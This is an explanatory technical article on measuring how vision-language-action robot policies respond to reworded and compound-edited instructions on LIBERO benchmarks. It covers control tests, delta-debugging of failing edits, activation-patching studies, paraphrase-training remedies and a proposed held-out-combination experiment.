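$$\text{language share} = \frac{\text{success with correct instruction} - \text{success with wrong instruction}}{\text{success with correct instruction}}$$

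OpenVLA-OFT had a language share of 2% on LIBERO-Object, where it fetched the original task's item in 96% of trials despite being given the wrong name. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and the older OpenVLA all had a share of 100%, because none of them ever completed the original task when given the wrong instruction.

A tester should run this control first, because rewording can do little harm when the share is low. If a paraphrase is no more misleading than another task's instruction, it can lower OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object by only about 2 points, so testing combinations there would be nearly pointless. A high share doesn't guarantee that rewording will hurt. π0.5 had a share of 67% on LIBERO-Object, but a paraphrase did not measurably lower its success.

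The wrong-instruction control is also useful after an attempt to make a policy more robust. When Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on paraphrases of the LIBERO-Goal instructions, the drop in success from rewording shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0. Success with the wrong instruction stayed at zero, so the policy hadn't become robust by ignoring language.

Luo and colleagues propose two further checks but report no results for either. The first is *paired outcome agreement*, the share of starting arrangements in which the original and reworded instructions lead to the same outcome. They intend it to stop a policy that fails under every wording from passing as robust. But such a policy has perfect agreement, and so does one that ignores language and always succeeds. The measure is informative only if the tester reports joint successes and joint failures separately.

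Their second check changes the requested goal and scores the robot on the new one, as Fei and colleagues did for LIBERO-Plus. Unlike measuring agreement, this exposes a policy that ignores the instruction. Raghavan and colleagues tested small policies on LIBERO-Goal with a strict version of this check, which required the robot to reach the new goal without completing the original one. The best policy did this in 21.7% of trials and completed the original task in 44.7%. Some of the new goals may have been physically too difficult for it. Choosing new goals from tasks the policy can already do avoids this problem.

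Another check takes less work because the robot doesn't have to move. Luo and colleagues showed four policies images from a task with two balls and swapped the name of the ball in the instruction. For π0.5, the swap moved the hand position predicted for one second later by 14.8 cm, compared with 7.0 cm between two predictions from the same instruction. For HY-Embodied, the figures were 7.3 cm and 8.8 cm, so changing the name had no more effect than the random variation between predictions.

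### Policies that fail everything

A lack of further losses is weak evidence of robustness when the success rate is already low, because it has little room to fall. In experiments by Raghavan and colleagues, a method called L2M lost only 1.6 points when the instructions were paraphrased, the smallest loss of the eight methods. But L2M succeeded only 7.1% of the time before paraphrasing and 5.4% after. The best method, DMPEL, lost about 8 points and still succeeded 70% of the time.

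A success rate close to what guessing would give can hide an interaction in the same way. A useful rule is to test for a harmful interaction only if the predicted success rate for the combination is well above the guessing rate. On LIBERO-Goal, where guessing gives about 10%, a tester looking for a 12-point interaction needs a predicted rate of at least 22%. Below that, the tester should record the result as "not measurable" rather than "no interaction".

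| Policy | Original wording | Reworded | Instruction for another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles rewording | Succeeds | Succeeds | Does the new task |
| Sensitive to wording | Succeeds | Often fails | Does the new task |
| Ignores language | Succeeds | Succeeds | Continues with the old task |
| Can't do the tasks | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the interaction under a different rule and judge how far it generalises. That requires:

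- the policy and software versions, and how the baseline compares with the published score
- every instruction in full, with its operations, its distance from the original and how it was written
- results with and without disputed rewordings (one of the researchers in the study by Li and colleagues rejected 78 of 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved)
- the starting arrangements, seeds and step limit, and any trials excluded because the simulator crashed
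- all four success rates, with the number of tasks, sentences and trials behind each
- the interaction, the rule used and whether its interval allows for the choice of tasks
- compound-only failures and compensated successes, next to the same figures from repeated runs of the original
- the result with another task's instruction
- the number of combinations tested, including the ones that showed nothing

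The following tables show how the main results might look for a verb synonym and an adverb. All the numbers are invented and assume ten LIBERO-Goal tasks with 50 starting arrangements each.

| Instruction | Success at the original task (%) | 95% interval over tasks | Completed another task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 93 to 99 | 0 |
| Verb synonym | 84 | 74 to 94 | 5 |
| Added adverb | 91 | 85 to 97 | 1 |
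| Both | 70 | 56 to 84 | 14 |
| Another task's instruction | 0 | Not calculated | 95 |

| Measure | Result | Same measure from three runs of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Additive interaction | −9 points (−17 to −1) | Not applicable |
| Compound-only failures | 12% | 2% |
| Compensated successes | 4% | 3% |

In this example, the additive rule predicts 79% for the combination, so the observed 70% is worse than expected. Chance explains few of the compound-only failures. The log-odds rule predicts 69%, so a tester who had chosen that rule would report almost no interaction. In nearly half of the failures on the combined instruction, the robot completed a different task, which suggests that the wording often led it to the wrong task rather than making its movements less precise.

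## How to find out why a combination failed

When a robot fails on "Could you carefully switch on the cooktop?", any of the four edits could be responsible, alone or in combination. A tester can find the edits that matter by undoing them one at a time. Explaining why they matter is harder, because several explanations fit the same drop in success.

### Undoing one edit at a time

The procedure starts from a compound that fails and shortens its list of edits:

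1. Rerun the failing instruction with new trials, next to the original instruction, to confirm that the failure wasn't chance.
2. Set a cut-off for failure in advance, such as a success rate below 50%.
3. Undo each edit in turn, keep the others, and run the resulting sentences.
4. If the robot still fails without a certain edit, drop that edit for good and repeat step 3 with the shorter list. Drop only one edit per round, since undoing either of two edits might change nothing while undoing both restores success.
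5. Stop when undoing any remaining edit restores success.

Software engineers use the same idea, *delta debugging*, to shrink an input that crashes a program. The success rates below are invented.

| Round | Instruction | Edit undone | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Could you carefully switch on the cooktop? | None | 24 |
| 1 | Carefully switch on the cooktop | Question form | 28 |
| 1 | Could you switch on the cooktop? | Adverb | 26 |
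| 1 | Could you carefully turn on the cooktop? | Verb | 82 |
| 1 | Could you carefully switch on the stove? | Noun | 86 |
| 2 | Switch on the cooktop | Adverb | 30 |
| 2 | Carefully turn on the cooktop | Verb | 84 |
| 2 | Carefully switch on the stove | Noun | 88 |
| 3 | Turn on the cooktop | Verb | 86 |
| 3 | Switch on the stove | Noun | 92 |

This robot copes with a new verb or a new noun but not with both, and the adverb and question form hardly matter.

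The search took ten instructions, while testing every combination of the four edits would take 16. With so few edits, it is better to run all 16, because the search can stop too early if one edit makes up for the harm done by another. The search avoids far more tests when the rewording is long. Ten edits have 1,024 combinations, but the search needs at most 56 instructions.

Sometimes no small set of edits explains the failure. If success climbs steadily from 24% to 45%, 65% and 85% as you remove the edits, the losses from individual edits have probably added up.

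### Five explanations for the same failure

Suppose a robot fails on "Switch on the cooktop". At least five explanations are possible, and they predict different results when the tester changes the sentence again.

| Explanation | Restore "turn on" | Restore "stove" | Try another new noun | Extra test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun was the only cue the policy used | Still fails | Succeeds | Fails | New verbs do no harm if the noun is familiar |
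| The verb and noun were backups for each other | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Each edit alone is nearly harmless |
| The sentence is too far from the training text | Improves | Improves | Depends on the distance | Single edits at the same distance fail as often |
| The word "cooktop" is harmful | Still fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | "Cooktop" also causes failures in other sentences |
| The request became ambiguous | May succeed | May succeed | Depends on the noun | People also pick the wrong task or answer "unclear" |

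To check whether a combined rewording failed because it is too far from the original instruction, a tester can compare it with single rewordings that match it on both parts of paraphrase distance. If the combined rewording fails much more often than each of them, distance is unlikely to be the cause.

More than one explanation can be true at once. A policy might use the verb as a weak backup for the noun and also have trouble with one particular noun. Recording which object the robot approached helps, since a harmful word might send it to the same wrong object every time.

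Some results bear on the first two explanations. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced the object names in LIBERO instructions with random nouns. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 98.0% to 81.5% for π0.5 and from 97.5% to 75.2% for GR00T N1.7. For two policies that also model how the scene will change, it fell from about 97% to 61.4% (LingBot-VA) and 49.0% (FastWAM). All four fell further, to about 10%, when a random sentence replaced the whole instruction, so the object names were not the only cue.

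The two highest figures look too good, however. Without object names, three of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions become "put the … on the …" and two become "put the … on top of the …", so even a policy that used the remaining words perfectly would average only 70%. Some object names, or hints of them, probably survived the replacement. The experiment still shows that these policies get a lot of information from the rest of the sentence.

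*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* gives more direct evidence about backups. It randomly replaced words in each instruction with a mask symbol, at rates that appear to be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Over the four LIBERO suites, π0.5's success rate fell from 95.2% to 92.7%, 82.7%, 69.6% and 55.5%. With a blank instruction it was 50.1%, so about 45 points depended on having an instruction. A policy that relied on a single word would have lost a fifth of those points, or nine, at the lowest masking rate. π0.5 lost 2.5, which suggests that other words, or the scene, often made up for the missing one.

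The older π0 lost 21.5 points at the same masking rate. At the highest rate it succeeded in only 7.8% of trials, compared with 25.2% for a blank instruction, so the mask symbols themselves must have done harm. An unfamiliar word could do the same. Shuffling the words lowered π0's success by about five points but did not lower π0.5's. When a new sentence structure leads to failures, the added words may be a more likely cause than the word order.

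### Large effects from single words

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) searched for single edits to an instruction that had large effects. They used a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO and a π0 model fine-tuned on tabletop tasks from the Bridge dataset. The π0 model had already been trained on rephrased instructions, so any sensitivity to wording it showed had remained after that training.

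They generated many rewordings of each task, and a language model used the results to propose sets of phrases that differed by one edit. They ran each phrase in simulation 50 times for π0.5 and 72 times for π0. They kept a set if the gap between its best and worst phrases was statistically significant and, for π0.5, at least 18 points.

| Policy | Edit | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "Stove" becomes "hot plate" in "switch on the stove" | 100% to 2% |
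| π0.5 | "Plate" becomes "dish" | −56 points |
| π0 | "Plate" becomes "dish" | −19 points |
| π0 | Add "purple" to "eggplant" in one task | +61 points |
| π0 | Add "purple" to "eggplant" in another task | −30 points |
| π0 | Add "black" to "keyboard" | +42 points |
| π0 | Add "yellow" to "plate" | −22 points |
| π0.5 | Add "black" to "bowl" | −20 points |

Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised success by 44 points. Human readers would hardly notice this edit, but it changes how the model splits the word into pieces.

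"Switch on the hot plate" changes both the verb and the noun of the LIBERO-Goal instruction "Turn on the stove". Restoring the noun fixes the failure, since "Switch on the stove" scored 100%. The removal procedure also needs a result for "Turn on the hot plate", which Watts and Cui don't give in their text. They report that "hot plate" failed wherever it appeared, including 0% when it named a destination, so a harmful phrase is a better explanation than lost backups. One possible reason is that "hot plate" contains "plate", the name of another object in the scene. A record of where the robot went would show whether it was heading for the plate.

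Familiar wording can also fail where a rewording succeeds. In one task, π0.5 succeeded every time with "Fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "Turn on the stove", a training sentence for LIBERO-Goal. π0.5 almost always succeeds on LIBERO-Goal's training sentences, so the 6% probably comes from a different scene. If so, the familiar sentence may have triggered a movement suited to the LIBERO-Goal layout.

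#### Edits that help in one place and harm in another

All three rules for predicting a compound assume that an edit measured in one sentence will have a similar effect in another. This assumption fails badly for "purple". The word's average effect over the two tasks is a gain of 15.5 points, which is about 45 points off for each task. A tester who reported only the average would conclude that the word helps.

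Watts and Cui suggest that colour words help π0 with objects that the Bridge training instructions never named, such as the keyboard, and hurt it with familiar ones, such as the plate. If the same pattern holds within a task, adding a colour might hurt with the original noun but help with an unfamiliar synonym. The single-edit test would then predict a further loss from adding the colour to the synonym, when the result would be a gain.

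The change of sign occurred between tasks whose objects and remaining wording also differed, so it doesn't show that two edits interact within one task. Because the sign can change between tasks, a tester should measure single edits on the same tasks as the compound, and an edit with an average effect near zero may still be important.

#### How common the swings are

Among 426 candidate pairs for π0.5, Watts and Cui found significant swings in 44% of those from tasks used in fine-tuning and 5% of those from other tasks. They did not correct for multiple tests, and they estimate that chance would produce about 21 significant pairs, or 5% of the total. Chance may therefore explain the 5% on other tasks, but the 44% is far too high to be due to chance.

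A language model proposed the candidates after seeing earlier results, so neither figure is the probability that an ordinary edit will matter. Watts and Cui also removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the losing phrase could have referred to more than one object, and kept sets in which the ambiguous phrase won. This is sensible for a study of wording, but it excludes one of the five explanations by design, so you can't tell from the remaining sets how often ambiguity causes failures in use.

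Convoluted rewordings similarly lowered π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on fine-tuned tasks. On other tasks, success fell from 52% to 48%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Watts and Cui conclude that fine-tuning makes the policy depend on memorised phrases.

### What happens inside the network

Researchers can also look for the cause inside the policy. The basic technique is *activation patching*, in which they run the network once with the original instruction and once with the changed one, copy the internal values at one point from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Three studies from 2026 use this or related methods.

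#### The task survives, but the movement is wrong

Yin and Zhang patched VLA-Adapter, which passes the output of a language model to a separate network that predicts movements. Just before the last block of the movement network, they replaced the features from a reworded instruction with those from the original. Success rose from 60% to 96%, and 96.8% of the difference in predicted movements disappeared.

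The patch's success doesn't quite prove their claim that the correct task information survived the language model, because the patch itself supplies the features of the original instruction. The patch would work even if the rewording had erased the task completely.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Yin and Zhang used eight tasks to find 32 directions in feature space that separated original instructions from reworded ones, then removed those directions from the features of two other tasks. Removing directions adds no information about which task to do, yet success rose from 55% to 90% (from 11 to 18 of 20 trials). The removal also cut the gap between the movements predicted for original and reworded instructions by almost half, while removing 32 random directions had no effect. With so few trials, the size of the rise in success is uncertain.

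VLA-Adapter's language model reads the instruction together with a camera image, while the movement network gets visual information through a separate pathway. Replacing the language model's image with a fixed dummy raised success on all of LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 61.6%. The changing images seem to worsen the shifts caused by rewording.

These results don't fully carry over to other designs. The best patch at any single layer recovered 31.3% of the difference in movements for π0.5 and 10.5% for SmolVLA, so neither model has one layer where the wording takes effect.

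Most of the rewordings in Yin and Zhang's diagnostic tests are compounds, such as "Slide open the cabinet's center drawer", and they didn't test the parts separately. The same method could show where an interaction arises. A researcher could measure how far a new verb and a new noun each shift the features, and whether the compound's shift is the sum of the two. If the shifts add up but the robot does much worse than predicted, the interaction probably arises in the movement network.

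#### Different policies react to different words

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed instructions from LIBERO-Long in five ways: they substituted synonyms, used more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, named absent objects, or left the instruction empty. For 10,000 recorded moments, they estimated how much each layer contributed to the resulting change in the policy's error, which is the difference between its action and the human demonstrator's.

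Reversing directions had the largest estimated effect on both policies. π0.5 reacted slightly more to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while GR00T N1.7 reacted more to nouns. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which is consistent with the policy responding to an unfamiliar noun without making much use of its meaning.

The evidence for the finding about π0.5 is weak. Wulff and Cangelosi used *attribution patching*, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of each patch from gradients instead of running the patch. When they checked some layers with real patches, the two methods agreed closely for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). They also measured errors on recorded data, not whether a robot completed the task.

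The researchers tested one kind of change at a time and acknowledge that their changes don't cover compositional phrasing. If the difference between the policies is real, the same combination could fail for different reasons in each, so a tester should repeat the removal procedure for every policy.

#### Information that the policy doesn't use

Jiang and colleagues asked for a different object in the same LIBERO-Object scene. The four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the requested object from the internal representations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with nearly perfect accuracy.

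That accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because the classifier used the representations of the instruction's own words, and "tomato sauce" and "BBQ sauce" start out as different inputs. The way fine-tuning rearranged those representations is more informative. Instructions that named the same object tended to cluster together before fine-tuning, whereas afterwards those from the same scene did so in the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this rearrangement causes the failures.

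The study's edits change the task rather than paraphrase it, and its main test uses scenes that reveal the task. It is relevant here as a warning about method. Finding the correct task inside the network after a combined rewording fails doesn't show that the policy used that information. To test this, a researcher has to change the information and see whether the robot's movement changes too.

### Do remedies carry over to combinations?

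#### Training on paraphrases

The usual remedy is to train the policy on more wordings. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) expanded 40 LIBERO instructions into 800, using new verbs, new nouns and polite forms. During training, a paraphrase replaced the original instruction 80% of the time. On the language tests in the Spatial suite of LIBERO-Plus, the policy succeeded 86.9% of the time when trained with these paraphrases and 74.6% when trained without them. Results on the six other kinds of disturbance hardly changed.

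The comparison used one training run per version, so some of the 12.3 points could come from variation between runs. It also used a suite where the instruction matters less than on LIBERO-Goal. Lee and colleagues don't separate single edits from combinations in either the training sentences or the test results.

A longer training run averaged 83.7% success on the language tests for LIBERO-Goal, but success fell from at least 95.6% at each of the first four difficulty levels to 66.5% at the fifth. It isn't clear whether the hardest sentences combine more edits. Labelling the edits in each sentence would be an easy way to find out whether paraphrase training stops working once edits are combined.

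A model can remain very sensitive to wording even after training on rephrased instructions. This training improved the success of the π0 tested by Watts and Cui on natural requests by about 20% in relative terms, but single edits still changed its success by up to 61 points.

#### Averaging over paraphrases

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a more systematic version. For each recorded moment, a language model writes *K* versions of the instruction, and the training averages the error over all of them:

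$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log \pi(a \mid o,\, l_k)$$

Here *a* is the demonstrated action, *o* is what the robot observes, *l*ₖ is one version of the instruction, and π is the probability the policy gives to the action. The policy can lower this error only by choosing the right action under every wording.

On reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions, the method raised π0's average success from 45.1% to 66.8% but left π0.5's at 75.6%. The averages cover five kinds of rewording, two of which are especially informative:

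| Rewording | π0 before (%) | π0 after (%) | π0.5 before (%) | π0.5 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant remark added | 55.8 | 83.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Objects described by their use | 7.4 | 28.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 |

The bottom row contains heavily reworded instructions that combine several edits. In one example, "put" becomes "set", the wine bottle becomes a "sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks", and the cabinet becomes "standing storage furniture". Both policies still failed on most of these instructions after training. The instructions are also long, odd and possibly ambiguous, so the failures don't show that combining edits was the problem.

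The lack of improvement in π0.5 may depend on which language model rewrites the test instructions. When DeepSeek-R1, a different model, rewrote them, average success on the four hardest kinds of rewording was 69.4% with the method and 63.3% without it.

#### Rewriting the request

Watts and Cui reworded the instruction before the robot moved, without changing the policy. A language model turned their test results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never replacing it with "dish". Another model then applied the rules once to each request.

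If a rewriter turns "Could you carefully switch on the cooktop?" into "Turn on the stove", it removes all four edits before the policy sees the instruction, so they can't interact. But the rewriter can't repair a truly ambiguous request, and it may delete a word that mattered, such as "carefully". If it restores only some of the original words, the remaining edits can still cause a failure.

The LIBERO version of the experiment comes close to testing transfer to combinations. The rules came only from comparisons between phrases that differed by one edit, and many of the 200 test sentences probably combined several edits, though Watts and Cui don't report how many. On natural-sounding rewordings of ten new tasks from the fine-tuned suites, the rules raised π0.5's success from 93.6% to 97.8%. They made no difference on ten tasks outside those suites.

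The tests also included 363 different requests for π0 from people who had watched videos of the tasks but never saw the original instructions. Rewriting these requests with the rules raised the success rate from 23.0% to about 28%. A rewriter without the rules reached about 25%, so roughly half the gain came from rewriting in general.

When Watts and Cui asked for rules that held across every task, the resulting set changed little and brought no improvement, which fits the results for "purple". Asking for rules that helped on average worked better. Such rules can still harm particular combinations, so testers should check the rewritten sentences as well as the overall score.

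#### Separating language from vision

The clearest evidence of improvement on combinations comes from Yin and Zhang, who used no paraphrases in training. They passed the instruction through T5, an older text-only language model, and fed T5's output into the policy. They then trained a new movement network on the original ten instructions. On LIBERO-Para, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 70.9% for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5% to 49.1% for SmolVLA.

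The results don't include a separate score for the combined rewordings, but the totals set a lower limit on the improvement. After the change, SmolVLA succeeded on about 2,010 of the 4,092 sentences, which comprise 1,129 single rewordings and 2,963 combined ones. Even if it succeeded on every single rewording, it must have succeeded on at least 881 combined ones, or 30%. Before the change, it succeeded on at most 183 sentences. Even if all of those were combined rewordings, its success rate on them was only 6%, so the rate rose by at least 23 percentage points.

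This shows that a remedy can help with combinations absent from training, but not that the interaction shrank, since the single rewordings may have improved as much or more.

### The missing test

None of these studies trains a policy on single edits and then tests it on combinations of the same edits. That experiment would show whether developers need to collect combined instructions. The 13 operations in LIBERO-Para are easy to cover one at a time, but they form 55 workable pairs and many more combinations of three or more.

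The test needs three versions of the same policy, trained on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps:

| Version | Language during training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original instructions only | Turn on the stove |
| Singles | Originals and single edits | Switch on the stove; Turn on the cooktop |
| Pairs | Originals, single edits and half of the pairs | The same, plus "Could you turn on the cooktop?" |

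All three versions are then tested on the other half of the pairs, such as "Switch on the cooktop" and "Could you switch on the stove?" Every word in these sentences must appear in the single edits, because otherwise a failure could come from new vocabulary instead of a new combination. The singles and pairs versions should also be trained on the same number of different sentences, so that one doesn't score higher just because it had more variety.

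If the policy trained on single edits does as well on the held-out combinations as the policy trained on pairs of edits, training on single edits is enough for combinations of that kind. If it handles single edits but does much worse than the pair-trained policy on the combinations, developers need to include combinations in training. If both do badly, learning some combinations doesn't help with others, and rewriting the request or changing the policy's design may be a better use of effort.

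The held-out set should include pairs that change only the action wording and pairs that also change the noun, with results reported separately. A policy could learn that "cooktop" means "stove" and still fail when an unfamiliar verb appears inside a question. Each version also needs several training runs, because a difference between two single runs might come from random variation rather than the language. Three runs of each version would mean training nine policies, which is feasible with a small model and the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks.
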